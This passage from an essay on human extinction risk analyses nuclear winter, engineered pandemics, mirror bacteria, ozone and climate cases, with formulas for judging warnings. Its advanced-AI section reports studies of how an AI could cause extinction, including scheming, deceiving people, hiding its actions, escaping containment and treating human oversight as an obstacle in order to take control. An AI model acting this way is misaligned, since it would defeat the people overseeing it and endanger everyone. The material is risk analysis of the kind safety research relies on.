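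Joshua Coupe and colleagues returned to the question in 2019. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls their work a replay of the 1983 study with modern climate models and an updated threat. They put 150 million tonnes of soot into two models of the atmosphere, and both produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would die in the famine after a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports their totals as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

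Smaller wars could also disturb the climate. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation of a regional war that releases 5 million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C on average in the first year, temperatures fall by up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the disruption lasts about six years. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot falls in the Southern Hemisphere, so distance from the war would not guarantee safety.

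In all these simulations, the researchers choose the amount of soot before the climate model runs. A model can therefore be right about what 150 million tonnes would do even if no real war would put that much into the stratosphere. The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would get there. Jon Reisner and colleagues calculated in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. Schiff counters with satellite observations of the 2017 Canadian forest fires, whose smoke lofted itself far up into the stratosphere. The observations show that soot can rise in this way, but they do not settle how much of it a burning city would produce or how much would rain out on the way up.

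A National Academies committee traced the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society, without doing its own modelling, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The uncertainty is relatively large at the beginning, because the behaviour of fires in modern cities is poorly understood, and at the end, because the outcome depends on how people react. The committee also found that many earlier studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer match the world's stockpiles, and that some assumed states would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked several modelling groups to run the same cases and compare results. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies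 urged researchers at the study's launch to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

This is sensible advice for most purposes, but extinction is an extreme case, and researchers who stop studying extremes will learn little about it. Smaller stockpiles also do not reduce the danger in proportion. The committee notes that the darkening may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so a war with half as many warheads could cause more than half the darkness. The levelling off would also limit how much darkness a much larger war could add. The committee's report does not cover every effect of a nuclear war, because its terms of reference excluded radioactive fallout.

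If the higher estimates are right, and a war and its famine killed 5 billion of about 8 billion people, some 3 billion would still be alive. Brian Toon, one of Turco's co-authors in 1983, allows for a higher toll. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces his October 2026 lecture, says explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and suggests that climate change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". That would still leave some survivors. Even Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people would leave tens of millions alive, and an argument for extinction would have to explain why none of them could find food anywhere.

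Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, a similar but more extreme shock that led to the extinction of about 75 per cent of known species. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, drew reassurance from the same event in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel, they would produce less ash than the asteroid did. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. His team concluded that some people would most likely survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

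Damage to the ozone layer, which Schell's argument had relied on, now looks like a smaller part of the danger to human life. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, a 2026 paper, estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. That number is tiny compared with the famine estimates, though it excludes any harm that ultraviolet light does to crops.

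In the formula, *c* is worrying for nuclear war because states keep the weapons ready and warning systems fail, and *g* is worrying because a few decisions can release enormous destruction. The case for extinction is weakest at *e*. Lower estimates of soot would reduce both *g* and *e*, and even the higher estimates don't by themselves show that *e* is high.

### Engineered pandemics

Disease has come closer than war to wiping out whole populations. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics after European contact killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. He knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path to extinction from a natural pandemic alone. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

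An engineered disease might escape some of the limits on natural ones, but the size of the human population would still make extinction difficult. In Scientific American, Vermeer calculates that a pathogen with a lethality of 99.99 per cent would leave more than 800,000 people alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To reduce 8 billion people to 5,000 by lethality alone, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill about 99.99994 per cent of them.

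This arithmetic is a little too reassuring, because it counts the survivors as one group. If they were scattered at random, a city of a million people would have about a hundred survivors, many of them too old or too young to have children, with no working hospital or food supply. But the arithmetic also assumes that everybody catches the disease. An island or remote settlement that closed its borders in time might survive with its families, skills and tools intact, and such a community could matter more to the future of the species than a larger number of scattered individuals.

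RAND's team nevertheless considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach complete lethality, and the main obstacle would be communities that isolate themselves once they understand what is happening. Extinction would therefore require controls on dangerous research and materials to fail first, then detection, treatment and quarantine, and finally isolation. Because a disease can't deliberately seek people out, isolation would probably work unless the disease arrived before the warning or someone deliberately pursued the survivors.

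Some engineered organisms might also attack the food supply or the wider environment, and isolation is a weaker defence against these. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that the group feared such organisms would resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Self-sufficient communities could then fall ill and lose their crops. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so prevention could still work before the other layers of defence are needed.

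### Advanced AI

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally fear that people could cause an AI catastrophe by turning a very powerful system into a weapon or by losing control of it. Software does not kill anyone by itself, so a full account of extinction also has to include a physical process that would kill even the last people, and the reasons they could not stop or survive it.

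The RAND team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to supply such an account. It started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would have refuted this. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

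The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's differing conclusions about nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely, but could not rule it out. They thought ordinary global warming would fall short of extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But they considered the deliberate mass production of far more potent greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, though they could not see how AI would be instrumental in it.

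This last finding undermines part of the original hypothesis. Numbers and dispersal protect people against bombs and diseases, which have to reach them one place at a time, but not against the whole planet becoming too hot to live on. The obstacles here are prevention and response, because production on that scale would need a great deal of industry and would have to escape international monitoring for long enough.

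RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The need to operate without people is currently a substantial barrier. As people died, power stations and data centres would stop working, and the AI might shut down before it killed the survivors. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception.

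RAND's requirement that an AI have the objective of causing extinction is more doubtful. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, without regard for whether people survive. Everyone would die as a side effect of its pursuing another objective. RAND's researchers argue that large-scale heating could not happen unintentionally, because an AI would have to hide it from human observers. That holds for an AI that people could still stop, but one that had already defeated human resistance would not need to hide the heating.

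The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on this subject, made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that a more capable AI need not be limited to three methods that human researchers thought of, and that taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

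The Dutch example shows that control can take much less effort than extermination, though the ratio leaves out the German invasion that preceded the surrender. It also shows why control and extinction need separate arguments, since the conquerors did not go on to kill the whole population. A commenter objected that the post had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. This is a fair defence of the study's scope. But loss of control would change the answer to RAND's own question by raising *g* and *e* in the formula together, since people under the control of a hostile system could not organise a response or keep their shelters secret.

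Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more cautious framework. Their paper is a failure-mode analysis, which means that they trace how a process could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. They do not assign a probability. They separate extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain control of their future. They stress that evidence for one link in the chain is not evidence for the whole. For an AI catastrophe that ended in extinction, the safeguards would have to fail roughly as follows:

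| Safeguard | What its failure would mean | Layer of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system pursues something its developers did not intend | Prevention |
| Evaluation | Tests do not reveal the danger | Prevention |
| Containment | The system acts beyond the limits set for it | Prevention |
| Governance | Institutions allow or overlook a dangerous deployment | Prevention |
| Intervention | People cannot stop the harm while it spreads | Response |
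| Preservation and recovery | No group survives that could carry on the species | Resilience |

The order is only illustrative. If a person uses an obedient system as a weapon, the system is still aligned with its user, and the weakness is in who had access to it. Gradual disempowerment may involve no sudden catastrophe, so the three-stage formula does not describe it well. Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in one universal equation, because different routes need different combinations of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula avoids this objection because it multiplies successive stages of a single risk, but it has to be worked out separately for each route.

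They express the worry about timing as a gap between what AI systems can do, *C*(AI), and people's capacity to understand and restrain them, *C*(control):

*G(t) = C(AI)(t) − C(control)(t)*

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. There is no agreed unit for either, so the equation cannot be used to calculate a date or a safe limit. Control may also remain adequate for a while as the gap widens, and even a gap that stays constant may already be dangerous.

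### How far the sceptical conclusion reaches

Sceptics conclude that killing everyone would be very hard. RAND's researchers found that, by the routes they studied, extinction would not be plausible unless somebody was seeking it, and that even then that actor would face significant constraints. The governments that hold nuclear weapons do not want to kill everyone, and probably could not do so with those weapons. The few groups that have wanted something close to extinction have lacked the means. Deliberate extinction would therefore require an actor with both a very rare aim and an unusual level of capability.

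One reply is that a disaster could lead to extinction without killing everyone at once. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and finance far from the blast zones, and overwhelm governments when people needed them most. Survivors of a wider collapse might never rebuild, and might then die from something that a technologically advanced society could easily have prevented. RAND's researchers accept this point, writing that a smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. How much this adds to the risk of extinction depends on how often collapsed societies recover, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an open question.

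Causes may also combine. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened on the runway at Tenerife in 1977, after a terrorist attack on another airport had diverted planes there and caused congestion. Neither the attack nor the congestion alone would have killed so many people. Similarly, a pandemic might strike while a war was disrupting vaccine production, so that each disaster weakened the defences against the other. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp consider what could happen if people cooled the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and a war then stopped the spraying. Temperatures could rise quickly among survivors who were already struggling. An analyst who tests each threat separately will therefore underestimate the total risk. But not every combination is likely, and two disasters that both spare remote islands may still spare them when they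 happen together.

The sceptical case is most vulnerable to future advances, because several of the barriers it relies on depend on the current state of technology. Machines still need human maintainers, few groups can engineer dangerous organisms, and governments can monitor heavy industry. Better robots and cheaper biology could weaken these barriers, while better vaccines, monitoring and shelters could strengthen others. Saying that some unknown technology might do what no known one can does not answer the sceptic, because that could be said of anything. But the sceptic cannot assume that today's barriers will still hold in twenty years. Anyone who finds that a technology could not kill everyone should therefore date the finding and list the barriers it depends on, so that people can check whether they still exist.

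## Testing whether a danger was foreseeable and solvable

A real omission, as defined earlier, requires a foreseeable danger, an available remedy and someone able to apply it. Showing that a technology could kill everyone does not establish that these conditions were met. To test an actual case, one has to pick a date and ask four questions. Was there evidence of the danger by then? Had the evidence reached people who were able to act? Did a feasible remedy exist? Was there still time to apply it?

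| Check | What counts as a pass | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A competent person who looked at what was then known would have called the harm a serious possibility | Someone, somewhere, had once speculated about it |
| Reach | People with the power to act had heard the warning, or would have if they had not avoided it | The evidence lay in a place where no decision-maker had reason to look |
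| Remedy | Something people could do, including refraining, would have greatly reduced the danger without creating a comparable one | Nobody had yet invented the remedy, or no set of governments could have agreed on it |
| Time | The remedy could have worked before the harm became irreversible | People could have started but not finished |

The evidence only has to show a serious possibility, because proof of an extinction would arrive too late to use. The time check is a sum:

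*time left > time to decide + time to put the remedy in place + time for it to work*

Even a warning that comes 40 years ahead is too late if governments need 15 years to agree, industry needs 10 to change its products and the atmosphere needs 50 to recover.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The energy released might then heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton took it more seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

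A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller compared these rates in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed the worst wherever data were missing. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, although the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. Reaching those temperatures would have meant heating a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, far beyond the power of any bomb then planned. Even then, collisions between light and electrons would have removed more energy and stopped the reaction.

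In 1942 the danger passed all four checks, so it deserved investigation. The people who raised it worked alongside those who could stop the project, stopping would have removed the danger completely, and they had three years. After the calculations were done, the danger no longer passed the evidence check, so testing the bomb was not negligent in this respect. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work had settled the question.

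Two features of the case are less reassuring. Hackaday dates the report to about six months before the July 1945 test, but the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to 1946. The decision to test therefore rested on earlier calculations, which the report summarised. Secrecy also meant that only people working on the bomb could check them. The report itself recommends further work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

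### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which reacts in a cycle:

*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

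The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The evidence that CFCs deplete ozone was good enough by 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences supported the proposed mechanism. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFCs in spray cans before the end of the decade. Substitutes for CFCs already existed for spray cans but took longer to find for refrigeration. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later strengthened this to a phase-out. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would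 return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Ozone depletion passed the checks even though scientists' models had predicted only a gradual thinning and nobody had predicted the hole. Diplomats negotiated the treaty before researchers had settled what caused the hole. Requiring an accurate forecast, or agreement on every mechanism, would have excused inaction in a case where action worked.

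Luck played a part too. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it. Even if people had taken the same care, they would have had little evidence and no time to act.

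### Climate change

Climate change passed the evidence check slowly. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. He had found the mechanism, but he expected the warming to take many centuries and to be beneficial. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about rising carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that a doubling would bring 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, a range that later work has narrowed but not overturned. A serious possibility of harm was therefore evident by 1979 at the latest. Governments clearly knew of it by 1992, when they signed a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Annual emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent.

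Climate change differs most from ozone depletion in its remedy. A few companies made CFCs, and customers hardly noticed the substitutes, but fossil fuels powered nearly the whole economy. In 1979 there was no cheap way to replace them all, though there were partial remedies. France began a large nuclear programme in 1974, for reasons unrelated to the climate, and by 1990 was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Governments could also have spent much more on solar power, which became cheap only in the 2010s.

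Whether there was time depends on how much warming we mean. In 1992 the world still had time to stay well below 1.5 °C. It no longer does, but it can still avoid 3 °C. Anyone judging this therefore has to specify the harm before running the checks, or the same record will support both "we failed" and "it is not too late". Ordinary warming is a clear case of a foreseen problem that people left largely unsolved, though the RAND study described earlier suggests it would not cause extinction.

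### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA almost entirely from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. The hypothetical mirror bacteria described earlier would reverse both. The 38-member group that called for a halt to work on them published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

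A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an overview from the autumn of 2026, explains the reasoning. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but viruses, predators and immune systems might all fail to recognise it. Most antibiotics also have a handedness, so they would probably do little against it. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but these would work much less well in a patient whose immune system did not help. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

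Much of the warning about mirror bacteria is extrapolation. The Straits Times points out that the only way to confirm whether they would spread unchecked is to create them. The warning still passes the evidence check because it rests on established biology and because several of the signatories had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. People who argue against their own research plans are unlikely to be exaggerating for gain. The signatories described a serious possibility of catastrophe, but they did not show that the last isolated groups of people would die.

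The warning about mirror organisms reached people in power within two years. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could build such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published on 28 July according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which it mentions in a single footnote.

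The remedy is not to make mirror organisms, which themselves promise hardly any benefit. Mirror molecules do have medical uses. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Some of the techniques for making such molecules would also help someone build a whole organism, and scientists disagree about how early in that research to draw the line. The prohibitions also have gaps. There is no binding global ban, and the American policy covers only federal funding. According to a note in it, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational design unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

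Agreement among most scientists may not be enough to prevent mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating it is a very bad idea. But in the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some might still try, because they doubt the danger, trust their containment or want a weapon. They argue that prevention must come before the first organism exists, since defence might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. The July policy may hinder that cooperation, because it also forbids federal funding of life sciences research in "countries of concern", a category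 likely to include China. Governments can still share risk assessments without funding joint experiments, but trust will be harder to build.

In 2024, the scientists estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Kalra and colleagues report expert estimates of "within the next few decades". Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was not mirror life, but building it was practice in the kind of assembly that mirror life would need. Defences are less advanced. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal from British researchers, late in the year, to detect mirror organisms by the way light twists as it leaves them, but they had not yet tested it.

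At the end of 2026, mirror life passes all four checks, though the remedy depends on cooperation that governments have not yet secured. If somebody creates a mirror organism in 2040 and it escapes, the danger will have been foreseeable.

### Why people leave foreseen problems unsolved

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond divides a society's failures into four stages. Its members may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to notice it when it arrives, notice it but not try to solve it, or try and not succeed. A slow change can escape notice because each year looks much like the last. People who do notice a problem may not try to solve it, because those who profit from it are often few and well organised, while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. Later research on climate change provides an example. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in 2023 that most of the warming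 projections made by Exxon's own scientists from the late 1970s onwards were accurate, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty.

Diamond's four stages are more reliable than his historical examples. His best-known example is Easter Island, where he thought the inhabitants cut down their last trees and their society then collapsed. A 2024 study of ancient genomes found no sign of the population crash his account implies. The four stages do not depend on this example, but they only identify where a failure occurred and do not explain why.

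The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins explain more in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). A predictable surprise catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. The leaders know the problem exists and is getting worse. Solving it would cost money now, while the benefit would come later and nobody would see the disaster that had been prevented. A small group gains from inaction and lobbies for it. Their leading example is aviation security before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials knew of the weaknesses and airlines resisted the cost of fixing them. The account fits climate change well. It fits ozone depletion less well, even though the costs there also came first. This suggests that these pressures can be overcome when the costs are small and the largest producers can sell a substitute.

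David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. CFCs are a mild example of the dilemma, because for the first forty years of their use nobody knew that their chlorine could damage the ozone layer. Mirror life is an extreme example, because the observation that would settle whether it is dangerous might also be the disaster. However, nobody depends on mirror life yet, so giving it up is still easy.

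The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*, 1956) that people can now make more than they can imagine. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people with one bomb, more deaths than anybody can picture, let alone mourn. Because feeling and conscience lag behind technical power, a person may know that a weapon could end the species and still treat it as ordinary equipment. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) counts Anders among the post-war thinkers whose questions present-day existential risk researchers have taken up, often without noticing that they had predecessors.

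Anders's claim is hard to test, and the record is mixed. Nobody could picture the ozone layer thinning either, yet governments acted on calculations. The physicists who checked whether the atmosphere would burn did not need to imagine it burning. Calculation can substitute for imagination when a few specialists have the power to decide. Because a number in a report rarely frightens anyone, calculation may work less well when millions of people have to make sacrifices.

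### Hindsight and false alarms

Past dangers look more obvious than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. When he told people that a particular outcome had happened, they rated it as more likely, and mostly did not realise that being told had influenced them. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) found the same effect in judgments of blame. About a quarter of the people they asked said that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. When they told others that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, more than half called the city negligent.

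This objection is serious, because anyone running the four checks on a past disaster already knows how it ended. It helps to use only documents from before a fixed date, but that isn't enough. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed how signals of the coming attack were lost in a mass of irrelevant and contradictory ones. A fair judge therefore has to look at the other warnings the same officials received that year, including warnings of things that never happened.

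Some warnings of disaster have been both very confident and wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared the battle to feed humanity lost and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed millions that decade, but not hundreds of millions, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. The defence that his warning helped to avert the deaths is weak, because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before the book appeared and Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent them.

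Self-replicating nanomachines are a different sort of false alarm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Forty years later nobody has built such a machine, and by 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that useful nanotechnology would not need one. His warning had no deadline, so events cannot refute it as they refuted Ehrlich's. But nobody had any of the components of such a machine in 1986, whereas for mirror life, chemists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. That is a reason to take mirror life more seriously, though it does not prove that mirror life is dangerous.

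### What a fair standard would do

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a defense of warnings about AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people who dismiss unlikely disasters often overlook this basic safety rule. Institutions already set their standards by how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

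The rule can be made more exact. Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, that the danger is real with probability *p*, that it would cause a loss *L*, and that the precaution would prevent that loss with probability *q*. On average the precaution is worth its cost when

*p × q × L > C*, or *p > C ÷ (q × L)*

If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution works half the time, it is worth taking whenever *p*, the probability that the warning is right, is above 1 in 500. If people acted on many separate warnings that each had a 1 in 500 chance of being right, about 499 in every 500 would be false alarms, and they would still break even. Ehrlich's mistake is therefore a reason to trust similar forecasts less, which lowers *p*, but not a reason to ignore the next warning.

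The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how much worse it can be to ignore a true warning than to heed a false one. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned six months before the launch that the seals might fail, and on the eve of the launch in January 1986 they argued for hours against flying in the cold. Heeding them would have meant only a delay if they were wrong, but seven people died because the warning was true and was ignored. Price notes that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Even at the managers' rate, a short delay might have been worthwhile. The case passes all four checks.

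But if *L* is enormous, the threshold falls almost to zero, and any alarm about extinction seems to justify any expense. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) compares such risks to black holes that suck in everything people could have spent on other purposes. He also likens the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to practise religion. Discounting very unlikely dangers does not solve the problem by itself, he says, because somebody has to choose the cut-off, and people cared about unlikely dangers in the first place because the stakes were so large. He asks people to count the whole "price of precaution", including the benefits that precautions delay and any new risks they create.

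A precaution can do great harm. Ehrlich supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries considered beyond saving, including India. If governments had followed this advice, they might have caused the famine they feared. In the formula, *C* would then have been millions of lives, and a warning with so little evidence behind it could not have justified the measure. The same caution applies to precautions against extinction, since some of them, such as Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, could do permanent damage.

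A fair standard would require less evidence for investigating a warning than for acting on it. A few physicists could check within months whether the atmosphere would ignite, so even a remote possibility justified the work. Abandoning the bomb in the middle of a world war would have required much stronger evidence. It is usually sensible to investigate first and take more drastic measures as the evidence improves. Mirror life is an exception, because by the time better evidence arrives, it could be too late for a remedy. But little would be lost by not creating it, even if the warning turned out to be false, because hardly anyone needs such an organism.

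## Estimating how much of the risk is self-made

The rule that a precaution is worth taking when *p × q × L* exceeds *C* is only as good as the estimate of *p*. Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from past cases, because there are none. Researchers can use humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the natural risk, but to estimate the self-made risk they mostly have to ask people for their judgement.

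### What survival so far implies

The hazard rate is the probability of extinction per year, given that it has not yet happened. If it has a constant value *h*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of surviving *T* years is very nearly

*P = e^(−hT)*

Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 10,000, *hT* would be 20, and humans would have had about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting this long. At a yearly risk of 1 in a million, *hT* is 0.2 and the chance is 82 per cent. Our survival makes the first rate almost impossible to believe but is quite consistent with the second.

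*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this reasoning to calculate how high the yearly risk could have been before our chance of surviving this long fell to 1 in 10, and how high before it fell to 1 in a million.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1 in 10 event | Yearly risk that makes it a one-in-a-million event |
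|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This method has the advantage of covering every natural cause at once, including causes nobody has discovered. The first ceiling does not mean that there is a 90 per cent probability that the true risk is below 1 in 87,000, because that probability would also depend on which rates seemed plausible beforehand. The bottom row is weaker evidence about any single species, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years while the genus survived. However, we are more numerous and more widespread than any of those species were. The top row is the safest to use, and it limits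 natural risk to about 0.7 per cent per century with near certainty, and to about 0.1 per cent with modest confidence.

Only survivors can look back, which may bias these estimates. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that can study its own risk will have a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would mostly have reached it early. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000, and science arose by chance, after a million years on average. Nearly all species would die out first, and the rest would typically have taken only about 1,000 years to reach science. Our record is much longer than that, so it is still evidence of low risk. In this model, correcting for the bias at most nearly doubles the ceilings.

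The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years, because then nobody could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Other species provide another check, since their survival has little to do with whether anyone can do science. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and even the higher estimates of mammal extinction rates fall below the ceilings in the top row.

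This calculation puts no upper limit on the risk from new technologies, because it assumes that the danger has stayed the same or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If they had carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction every year since 1945, the chance of surviving until 2026 would have been about 20 per cent, so our survival does not rule out even a rate that high. For engineered diseases and advanced AI, the record is shorter, and the danger probably changes from year to year.

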